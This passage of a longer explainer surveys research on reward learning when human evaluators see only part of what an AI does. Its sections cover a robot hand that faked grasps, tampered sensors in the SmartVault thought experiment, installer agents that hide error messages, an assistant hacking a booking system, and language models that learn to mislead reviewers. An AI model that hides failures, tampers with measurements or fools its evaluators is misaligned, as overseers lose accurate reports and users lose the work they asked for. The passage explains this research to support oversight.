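Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the person's action probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. The number c measures how sharply an action distinguishes between similar rewards. The theorem requires that once raising the reward for something makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive. Hong and colleagues argue that this condition is usually natural, but they give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

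The glasses satisfy this condition, with c = 1/4. A model that leaves out the late stop has D = 2, so the squared error is at most 16 and the error at most 4 cm, which is the error the learner made. If the model accounts for half of the overshoot, D falls to 0.5 and the error to 2 cm, so even a partial correction helps.

Hong and colleagues prove that when people misunderstand the controls, D is at most proportional to the size of their mistake. But the constant includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so the guarantee is weak when distant rewards matter.

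Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was. They gradually changed the learner's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to a policy cloned from the recordings, and the error in the inferred location fell as the model improved. This is good evidence that better models help, but the reward had only one unknown number, and the clone stood in for the real players.

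Developers don't always have to write such a model by hand. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the relationship between behaviour and reward from data.

### Separating poor perception from costly movement

Researchers who study human movement face the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone may reach slowly for a cup because they can't see it clearly, because their hand is unsteady or because moving fast takes effort. *Inverse optimal control* infers the costs behind such movements, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, developed a version for linear systems in which noise grows with the size of the signal. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, extended the approach to more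 realistic movements, such as those of a two-jointed arm. They assume that a person reaching for a target tries to minimize

(final distance from target)² + c_v × (final speed)² + c_a × (total squared effort)

The method estimates the two costs, c_v and c_a, and the noise in the person's perception and movements. An observer can't record what the person saw, what they believed or the commands they sent to their muscles. So for each set of values it tries, the method tracks the beliefs the person might hold and calculates how likely the recorded movement is. It then adjusts the values to make that movement more likely.

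Straub and colleagues tested this on simulated movements, for which they knew the true values. In the reaching task, the median error was 11%, against 93% for an earlier kind of method that did not model perception. In a task of walking to a target, the errors were 31% and 199%.

In another test, a simulated person has to reach a target in a room with one light, and the farther they are from the light, the less accurately they can tell their own position. They first walk to the light, away from the target, to find out where they are. The earlier method inferred that this person liked being in the bright part of the room. Straub and colleagues' method correctly inferred that the person had little or no such preference and was compensating for poor perception.

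The method needs a mathematical description of the movement and the noise. It would probably fail if the person were torn between two very different beliefs about where they were, and it is unlikely to work with many unknown values at once.

Later work has used more realistic cost functions. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the weights on different costs change during a reach. It reproduced people's joint angles with an error of about 6 degrees, compared with 10.4 degrees for one fixed set of weights. Niehues (2025) compared cost functions on several sets of human data. In every set, a function that penalized errors in one direction more than the other described people's behavior better than squared error, and in four of five sets the best description also penalized effort.

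Averaging out an operator's random slips may not recover their preference when slips in one direction are worse than slips in the other. If dropping a glass off the table is much worse than placing it too far in, an operator with an unsteady hand will aim farther from the edge to be safe. Their average distance will then be greater than the one they would choose with a steady hand. A learner that takes this average as the preferred distance will keep the safety margin, even on a robot precise enough not to need it.

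## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

Demonstrators supply the actions that a machine learns from, but evaluators only judge the machine's own actions, so training on their judgements can produce behaviour that no person would have demonstrated. In 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging it.

The hand came out of a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind on goals that people can recognize more easily than they can write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method, and OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences* describes the hand. In the method's main demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers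 also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

### The training loop

Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted in the simulation, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn more reward. The rewards came from a reward model, which scored each pair of observation and action.
2. The system picked pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long. A person chose the better clip, called a tie or said that they couldn't compare the two.
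3. Supervised learning adjusted the reward model to predict the person's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the rewards in each clip added up.

The researchers trained several reward models at once and mostly asked people about the pairs on which those models disagreed. People saw only around 0.1% of what the policy did, according to *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), and the reward model scored the rest.

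An appendix to the full version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reprints the instructions to the contractors who compared clips. The contractors were to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and to avoid answering "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. In one task, a pendulum could swing off the side of the screen, and the contractors had to prefer a clip with a visibly upright pendulum to one where they couldn't see it. That rule stops a policy from gaining by swinging the pendulum off the screen. It would not help with the hand, because an evaluator who thinks they are watching a grasp doesn't know that anything is hidden.

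The standard versions of the robot tasks penalize large torques, the turning forces at the joints. The researchers had removed this penalty because evaluators watching a clip couldn't see torque directly either.

### Why the reward model learned the wrong thing

OpenAI's post doesn't list the inputs to the hand's policy. In the paper's simulated robot tasks, the policy and the reward model received numerical readings sufficient to calculate the true reward, which depended on distances, positions and velocities. The evaluators had only a flat picture, but if the hand's policy received readings like these, it had information about how far the hand was from the object.

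An object appears in a camera image at a horizontal position of x/z, where x is its distance to the side and z is its distance from the camera. An object 20 cm to the right and 100 cm away appears at 0.2. A hand 10 cm to the right and 50 cm away also appears at 0.2, even though it is half a metre short of the object. The hand looks twice as large as it would at the object's distance, but someone watching a two-second clip with nothing to compare it with could easily miss that.

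Evaluators who can't tell real grasps from apparent ones choose each about half the time. Training therefore pushes the reward model towards giving both the same score, which matches the evaluators' choices even though only a real grasp accomplishes the task.

The safeguards in the loop would not have caught this. All the reward models learn from the same evaluators, so nothing in their training would make them disagree about the two grasps and prompt the system to request another comparison. If an evaluator answers "can't tell", the system discards the comparison without lowering the reward for the false grasp.

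Equal scores don't explain why the policy settled on the false grasp. With the dry wall, paint was cheaper than plumbing. The likely difference here is how easily a policy that starts with random movements finds each behaviour. To look right, the hand can be anywhere along the line between the camera and the object, but to grasp, it has to reach the object and close its fingers correctly. OpenAI doesn't discuss this. (Lang and colleagues later worked out formal conditions for failures of this kind.)

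OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene. The lines made it easy for the evaluators to judge depth, so real and false grasps no longer looked the same.

The published record of the case is two sentences and an animation. OpenAI doesn't report how often the hand did this, how many comparisons it had learned from, whether some evaluators noticed, or how well it grasped once the lines were added. None of the eight robot tasks in the paper involves grasping. The case is good evidence that such a failure can happen, but it doesn't show how common the failure is.

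Leike and colleagues give a different example of a policy exploiting its reward model. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, an agent playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win. The reward model had overestimated the value of situations it had no feedback on. Further feedback could have corrected this, whereas more feedback on the robot hand from the same camera would have repeated the evaluators' mistake.

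### The diamond in the SmartVault

The white lines worked because the researchers knew what the evaluators were missing. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use a thought experiment to ask what people could do without that knowledge.

The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond with sensors and actuators. Its AI contains a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search finds the actions that score best. Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the predicted video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can score as well as one that stops a thief.

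More cameras would help, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu recommend having many independent sensors. As with the damp meter, these wouldn't have to be perfect if they made it harder to fake the diamond's safety than to guard the diamond. But that would depend on the system, and a capable enough planner might find a way to fool them all. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a method that works even in the worst case, and they consider it dangerous to rely on adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from its own security system.

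To predict that a tampered-with camera will still show a diamond, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Their alternative is therefore to train a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Getting a model to reveal information it represents internally is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

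People can label the answers only in cases they understand, and two very different reporters would give the right answers in those cases. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the planned actions.

| What happened | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
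| Nobody touched the diamond | A diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| A thief openly took it | An empty pedestal | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief left a perfect fake | A diamond | "Gone" | "Still there" |

If training covers only the first two rows, both reporters fit perfectly, and learning the human simulator would be goal misgeneralization. Adding the third row makes things worse because people would label the fake "still there", which would penalize the direct translator for its correct answer. The search could then select plans that fool people, because the reporter would confirm what they already believed.

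There is some reason to hope for the direct translator, since the predictor already models what is going on and translating may therefore be the most natural way to answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find this plausible but not good enough. They test each proposal by trying to describe a situation in which it fails, and they found one for every proposal they examined in detail. They still hoped that by the end of 2022 researchers would make significant progress towards a solution, or at least understand why the problem was hard.

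### Tests of measurement tampering

*Measurement tampering* occurs when an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a bad result look good. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four text datasets to test whether a language model's internal representations can be used to detect it.

One set turns the vault into short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond in a list, and then a "protector" and a "robber" alter the list or the code around it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector rewrites the shine and description checks so that they always pass, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock.

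The detector learns from a trusted set, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, where they may not be. It never receives the true answers for the untrusted set. It must separate programs in which the diamond is safe from those that merely pass all three checks.

The most consistent technique was to look for signs of failed tampering. If one check fails and two pass, something odd has probably happened. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations to recognize such cases, hoping it would also flag programs where the tampering had fully succeeded.

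| Examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Four techniques did much better than simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI that may fake its profits | Looking for botched tampering worked best, but was far from perfect |
| Artificial text-editing puzzles | Looking for botched tampering beat the baselines, but not by enough to solve the task |
| Programs that may pass their tests but be wrong | No technique made much progress beyond the baselines |

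The results were best on the diamond programs, which Roger and colleagues consider the least realistic set, and worst on the test-passing programs, which they consider the closest to a problem developers would soon face. The test-passing programs were also difficult for other reasons, since the models could barely predict which tests would pass. Roger and colleagues constructed all the tampering themselves, so the results don't show how well these techniques would work against a system that had learned to tamper.

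After publishing the SmartVault report, the Alignment Research Center pursued a related idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which treats a prediction that the diamond will only appear safe as an anomaly to detect.

### Eliciting latent knowledge in 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a training method that uses feedback and depends only on how the system behaves can't be guaranteed to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Feedback can't depend directly on facts that the developers don't observe, so a system that simulates the evaluators can do as well in training as an honest one. The method provides no basis for choosing between them.

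The theorem rules out a guarantee, but training may still be likely to produce honest systems. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings, as Roger and colleagues' classifiers do.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, describe the evaluator in each training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any the model has encountered and hope that the model's behaviour improves to match. In one test, a language model judged whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. It earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the prompt said the evaluator was.

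When the prompt then described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. However, three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect. The test was also easier than the SmartVault because rejecting wrong answers already earned more reward whenever the reward for accepting them was below 1, and because the descriptions of the evaluator were accurate. Developers who don't know what their evaluators are missing would struggle to write accurate descriptions.

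### Vision-language models as robot evaluators

Paying people to watch thousands of robot attempts is expensive, so developers increasingly give the job to *vision-language models*, which process images or video together with text. These models make some of the same mistakes as the people who judged the robot hand.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch with a vision-language model's estimates of progress as the only reward. With GPT-5 as the judge, robots reached a 50% success rate on only 7 of 40 tasks, and with Gemini 3 Pro on 5. In many of the failures, the judge gave high progress estimates when the robot had achieved almost nothing. The judges mistook a blocked view for lifting, or closeness for a grasp, and the policies learned to position objects or the camera to produce these errors.

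The researchers also trained their own judge, SOLE-R1, on videos that included failed attempts. It led to 50% success on 24 tasks. They reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge imagined a success | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| View left the object's state unclear | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Judge missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |

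SOLE-R1 usually gave a low score when it couldn't determine whether the robot had grasped something. This made it harder to fool but sometimes gave the robot too little reward to learn from. Cautious scoring therefore avoids rewarding a hand that only appears to grasp, but it risks overlooking real progress.

Extra cameras can reduce this uncertainty. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) tested judges on 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, each a success, a partial success or a failure. Its own judge classified 83.9% correctly from one view and 92.8% from several, so the extra views cut its errors by more than half. Two earlier single-view judges scored below 40%, where guessing would score about 33%. The paper attributes their low scores mainly to objects disappearing from view, but its own judge did far better with a single view, so most of their shortfall must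 have another cause.

A model may also fail to use the views it has. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. One attempt closely resembles the 2017 case. From one camera, some grapes seem to be in the robot's gripper, but two other cameras show them still on the table. A model given all three views answered that the robot had succeeded. In *World Action Agent* (2026), a model controlling a robot made a similar error. It judged that both fingers were around a box, although the side view showed that they weren't, and detected the mistake only after the gripper had closed on nothing.

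The best model in FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing gets 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on successes and on failures. Models did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depended on close contact between parts. In the written reasoning that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected, models often identified the doubtful point and then assumed success anyway. They didn't inspect the errors systematically, so this is only suggestive. The one model they measured wrote longer reasoning when it was wrong. Cropping the images to the part that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 points.

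The false successes therefore have two causes, which need different fixes. When a grasp and a near miss look the same from one camera, a second camera helps, as the white lines did in 2017. Another view does little for a model that already has the decisive image and misreads it. Touch sensing might help with both, since a gripper that closes on nothing meets no resistance. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force and torque or sound, but the benchmark gave the models only images and the task instruction.

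## The software installer that hid its error messages

In its account of the robot hand, OpenAI described evaluators rewarding a false success but didn't explain when to expect this. Lang and colleagues worked out a theory of when this happens, using examples small enough to calculate completely. In these examples, a software agent installs programs by typing commands, and the evaluator sees only a log of what the commands print. The agent can change what appears in the log by adding `2> /dev/null` to a command, which discards its error messages, or `--verbose`, which makes it print much more than usual.

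The examples resemble products people were already using in 2024. ChatGPT could read web pages that its users never saw, and users could still rate its answers with a thumbs up or down.

### What standard training maximizes

Let s be the full sequence of states in one attempt, G(s) its true return, and O(s) the log it produces. The log is a deterministic function of s, but different sequences may produce identical logs.

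After seeing a log o, the evaluator assigns a probability B(s′ | o) to each sequence s′ that might have produced it. The evaluator then values the attempt at its expected return under this belief, which is its *apparent return*:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

The evaluator compares attempts using the Bradley–Terry formula, but with apparent returns in place of true ones. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Given enough comparisons, it recovers G_obs (up to a constant) and treats it as G. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximizes

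J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs(s) over the attempts that π produces

when it should maximize J(π), the average of G(s). In other words, training favours the policy whose work looks best to the evaluator. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* traces the problem to a mismatch, in which the reward model reads the whole attempt while the evaluator's view is obstructed. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

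In the dry-wall example, the learned scores of 5 for fixing the pipe and 7 for painting were apparent returns. The true returns were 7 and −11.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can err in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The owner of the damp wall overestimated the paint job by 18 and underestimated the repair by 2.

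They then average each error over the attempts a policy produces, and compare the trained policy with the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the trained policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
- *Overjustification* means that the trained policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower J. It corrects the evaluator's doubts at the expense of the task.

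In an interview with Filan (2024), *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrated both behaviors with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, see him working. The detour gives them accurate information, but they would rather have a clean house and an undisturbed evening.

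Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything or to have a model of the evaluator's mind. Lang and colleagues count behaviour as deceptive if it raises approval by making the evaluator's beliefs less accurate, even if the agent arrived at it by trial and error.

The comparison with the best policy also limits what counts as deception. Emmons gives the example of a robot that could read someone the phone book but doesn't. The person knows less than they could, but this isn't deceptive if the names don't affect the task. But Filan points out that a policy could count as deceptive merely for being less informative than an ideal policy that no real training would find. The team considered allowing other reference policies, but decided this would give users of the definition too much freedom to choose a misleading one.

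### Why a wrong policy must show at least one of them

Theorem 4.5 in the paper applies when observations are deterministic. If the policy that scores best under RLHF is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not score best under RLHF, then the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best policy.

The proof starts from the fact that an evaluator can't both overestimate and underestimate the same attempt. The difference between apparent and true return is therefore always E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over a policy's attempts gives

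J_obs(π) − J(π) = average E⁺ − average E⁻

Replacing the truly best policy with RLHF's choice raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. It is called deceptive inflation when overestimation and J_obs both rise, and overjustification when underestimation and J both fall.

For the damp wall, the left side is −2 for fixing the pipe and 18 for painting. Overestimation rises from 0 to 18 and underestimation falls from 2 to 0, so painting meets both definitions. The formal definition of overjustification is broader than the example of the child with the broom suggests, because it includes painting even though the painter isn't trying too hard to prove that the work was done.

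The same equation limits the harm. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) states that an inferior policy can look optimal only if a more favourable evaluation error makes up for its loss in true return. Painting loses 18 points of true return, but the owner's error shifts by 20 points in its favour. If evaluators' average errors could differ by at most 5 points between policies, RLHF's choice could be at most 5 points worse than the best policy.

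The theorem does not imply that the trained policy looks better than it is. Lang and colleagues describe four actions, a to d, where a looks the same as b and c looks the same as d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is worth 10, b −100, c 5 and d 3, and that the evaluator considers both members of each pair equally likely. Then a and b each look worth −45, while c and d each look worth 4. The agent chooses c over d because d occasionally leads to b. The evaluator slightly underrates c, but a would have been twice as good.

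### When hiding an error pays

In the first installer example, the agent has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The agent earns a reward of 1 for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails, and a further r if it hides the failure. CUDA installs successfully with probability p.

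Once the drivers are installed, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. A successful installation prints a message either way. If the log contains a message about the drivers but none about CUDA, the agent either stopped or tried, failed and hid the error. The evaluator assigns probability p_H to the hidden failure.

The table shows the results for p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5.

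| After installing the drivers | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy is to try installing CUDA with normal logging, but hiding errors looks best to the evaluator. This is deceptive inflation, since the evaluator overestimates the policy that hides errors by 1.5 on average.

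Hiding errors makes a difference only when the installation fails, so the chance of success doesn't affect whether it pays. A logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. A log that doesn't mention CUDA looks worth 1 − p_H(5 + r). The agent gains by hiding failures whenever the second number is higher, which happens when

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is about 83%. An evaluator who suspects a hidden failure behind four out of five silent logs will still train the agent to hide failures, because an error message confirms a failure, while a silent log might mean the installation worked. The threshold falls to 50% when r is 5 and to 20% when r is 20, so evaluators who care more about hidden failures can be less suspicious and still avoid training the agent to hide them.

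Above the threshold, RLHF selects the right policy. An agent that tries to install CUDA with normal logging always produces a success or error message, so distrusting silent logs lowers the score for hiding errors but not for an honest attempt. More suspicion didn't help the owner of the damp wall, because a repaired wall looked the same as a painted one.

When CUDA is unlikely to install, with p below one third, the best policy is instead to stop after the drivers, which always leaves a silent log. An agent that tries CUDA and hides errors leaves the same log when it fails, but sometimes it succeeds visibly. It therefore looks better to the evaluator, so RLHF never produces an agent that stops, whatever the evaluator believes and however large r is.

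Suppose p = 0.1, r = 1 and p_H = 0.9. Stopping is worth 1 but looks worth −4.4 to the evaluator. Trying CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5 and looks worth the same, so it looks like the best option. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, which is an example of overjustification. It does so because a visible failure looks better than no output, which the evaluator might mistake for a hidden failure.

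An agent may also hide or reveal things it didn't cause. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, chance determines the starting state, and the agent's next move affects whether the evaluator can tell what it was. The agent gives up a reward if collecting it would reveal a bad start, and it accepts a loss to reveal a good one.

### When distrust produces verbose logs

In the second example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. After Python is installed, a working copy of NumPy adds 5 to the reward and a failed attempt subtracts 1. Normal logging prints only errors, so a successful installation produces no output. Verbose logging prints a message when installation succeeds, but the user dislikes reading the long output, which subtracts r from the reward.

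If the log stops after Python, NumPy may have installed silently or the agent may never have tried to install it. The evaluator assigns probability p_D to a silent installation. The values below use p = 0.5 and r = 1.

| After installing Python | True value | Apparent value if p_D = 0.9 | Apparent value if p_D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Try NumPy with normal logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
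| Try NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting evaluator trains the agent to stop and take credit for work it hasn't done. A distrustful evaluator trains it to produce long logs that the user doesn't want. The agent switches from verbose logging to stopping when

p_D > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

which is 30% with these numbers.

Neither evaluator ends up with the best policy, which is to try installing NumPy with normal logging. Stopping guarantees a silent log, while an attempt with normal logging produces a silent log if the installation succeeds and an error if it fails. Stopping therefore always looks better, even though it accomplishes nothing.

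The two mistakes are not equally harmful. Verbose logging loses 0.5 points compared with the best policy and stopping loses 2, so a cautious evaluator would do better to err on the side of distrust. Emmons calls overjustification a tax on caution. He also sees it as a hopeful sign, because it means that RLHF creates an incentive to inform people as well as to deceive them. The person, not the agent, bears the loss from overjustification, which can be larger than 0.5 points and reaches 3.5 in the unlikely-CUDA example.

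### How the simulations compared with the theory

Lang and colleagues tested these thresholds by training reward models on a simulated evaluator's preferences. For every possible pair of attempts, they calculated the exact probability that the evaluator would prefer each one. They trained a reward model on those probabilities without accounting for the fact that the evaluator saw only the log, then calculated the best policy for the learned reward. In both examples, they kept p at 0.5 and varied r and the evaluator's belief.

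In the CUDA example, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy results also matched the theory, except in four cases where the agent chose verbose logging after the theory predicted that it would stop.

The paper doesn't explain the exceptions, but they may result from the design of the reward model, which gave each state a reward and added up the rewards. In a forum post about the paper, Lang and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may be unable to represent the apparent return, though they don't expect this to change the overall conclusions.

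Some set of state rewards can reproduce every apparent return in the CUDA example, but none can in the NumPy example. There, the evaluator gives extra credit to an agent that installs Python and then stops, because it might also have installed NumPy. But the other attempts already determine the value of installing Python and then stopping, and that value doesn't include the extra credit. A model that compromises between the two values will tend to undervalue stopping, which would favour verbose logging, as in the four exceptions.

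The simulations confirm the calculations but provide no evidence about human evaluators, because the simulated evaluator was designed to follow the formula. People don't calculate an expected return over every possible sequence of events. Lang and colleagues suggest that they instead form beliefs about a few important features, such as whether the software works. The 83% threshold therefore doesn't predict how suspicious a human reviewer needs to be.

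### An evaluator who learns what the agent does

The theory also assumes that the evaluator's belief stays the same while the agent changes. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for every policy in the unrealistic case where the evaluator knows the exact policy, knows how the environment works, and reasons perfectly. Such an evaluator could give correct feedback without seeing any logs, by calculating how well the policy would do on average.

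The proof shows that the errors come from not knowing the policy as well as from the missing observations. Emmons notes that people whose estimates always matched the true value would avoid both failures, but even perfect reasoners can lack the evidence to make such estimates. Their beliefs can be right on average across many possible agents but still wrong about the particular agent they are evaluating.

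Learning from experience could help in the CUDA example, at least when CUDA is worth trying. If the agent hides every failure, every silent log means there was a hidden failure. An evaluator who discovers this will raise p_H to 1, and the agent will no longer benefit from hiding errors. Once the agent logs its errors, silent logs disappear, but the evaluator has to stay suspicious of them. If the evaluator relaxes, the incentive to hide errors returns.

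Filan described this as a problem of finding an equilibrium. An evaluator who thinks the agent is 80% likely to be deceptive will get an agent that overjustifies, and one who thinks it is 1% likely will get a deceptive agent. Emmons said the team had considered letting evaluators choose their beliefs strategically to get better behaviour. The team had not yet analysed how training could reach a good equilibrium.

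### What the model leaves out

In the model, the log depends only on the state of the computer. The agent can suppress an error, because a hidden failure and a logged failure count as different states, but it can't tell the evaluator that CUDA works when it doesn't. Lang and colleagues exclude such reports from their analysis, giving the example of an AI system that manages someone's savings and tells them the savings are growing when they aren't. A modeller could treat a report as part of the state, but would then have to specify how much the evaluator trusts what the agent says.

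The model also stops at the end of the installation attempt, and *RLHS* (2025) criticizes the analysis for leaving out what users later do because of their false beliefs. Someone who thinks NumPy is installed might promise a colleague results by the evening. The payoffs in the examples could include an average penalty for such consequences, but they don't describe the user's later decisions.

In other ways, the argument extends beyond RLHF, because the equation behind the theorem doesn't depend on how anyone found the policy. Emmons therefore expects the same trade-off in any process that maximizes how good a person thinks the outcome is, although he hadn't checked the mathematics when he said so. Filan adds that the agent needn't be trying to impress anyone. A person who picks the best-looking policy from a list could face the same problem.

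### Is the result trivial?

Part of the problem is that no reward based on observations can make an agent prefer the better of two states that produce the same observation. A commenter on the forum post called this "a somewhat trivial fact" and noted that an agent could do arbitrarily badly even if people's values were known exactly.

The damp wall can also illustrate a similar example in the paper's appendix. Suppose that fixing the pipe usually leaves the wall dry but sometimes leaves it damp, painting always leaves it dry, and doing nothing always leaves it damp. The agent paints if the owner rewards dry walls more than damp ones, and does nothing if the owner rewards damp walls more. If the owner rewards both equally, the agent has no reason to prefer any of the three. No way of scoring the wall by its appearance makes the repair the best choice, so a better model of how people choose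 wouldn't help.

Replying to the comment, Leon Lang agreed that knowing the apparent return exactly would not solve the problem. The theorem is also simple once its terms are defined. If a worse policy looks at least as good as the best one, the evaluator must be judging the worse policy more favourably, relative to its true value, than the best one. The theorem doesn't predict how often RLHF will choose a wrong policy.

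However, the fact that two states can look the same doesn't reveal what kind of mistake to expect. The theorem shows that hiding failures is only one possibility and that an agent may also waste effort proving its success. The installer examples go further by calculating when each happens, and they include a case where no level of suspicion leads to the right policy. (The paper's later theorems ask how much a learner could recover if it knew the evaluator's beliefs.)

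Researchers can also test a prediction of the theorem without measuring anyone's beliefs. Suppose a language model's answers are either right or wrong, and evaluators always feel certain which they are. The average overestimation error is then the proportion of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the average underestimation error is the proportion that are right but rejected. If training makes answers look better without making more of them correct, evaluators must accept a larger share of the wrong answers, reject a smaller share of the right ones, or both.

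## Reviewers who cannot fully check a language model's work

The evaluator in the installer examples had no way to see a hidden error. Someone reviewing a language model's code may see every line and still miss the bug, because reading it all would take hours or because they don't know enough about the subject. If a correct answer and a persuasive wrong one look the same to a reviewer after three minutes, they are aliased for that reviewer, even if another hour would reveal the difference.

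A reviewer may also lack access to something that someone else could easily look up. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Anca Dragan, 2024) describes a user who asks an assistant to reserve a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up, just as they would if a table had been free. In another version, the assistant never mentions that the restaurant is full and persuades the user to eat somewhere else, and the user again gives a thumbs-up.

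### Approval and correctness under time limits

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used paid human reviewers on two tasks to test whether RLHF makes answers look better without making more of them correct.

In the question-answering task, each item had a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a question and two possible answers. The model chose an answer and argued for it. Thirty-five reviewers could consult the passage and had three minutes per item to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program. Reviewers earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

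These reviewers did not supply the training signal. For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, because reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple.

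| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the reviewers did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

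The table also makes it possible to work out where the extra approval came from. Let F be the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and N the share that are right but rejected. Then

approval = share correct − N + F

error rate = F + N

If correctness stays the same, the changes in approval and error determine the changes in F and N. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, so F rose by about 14 points and N barely changed. Almost all the additional approvals were therefore of wrong programs, a pattern much like deceptive inflation. In question answering with the task-specific reward, F rose by about 11 points and N by about 5, so the reviewers also rejected more of the right answers.

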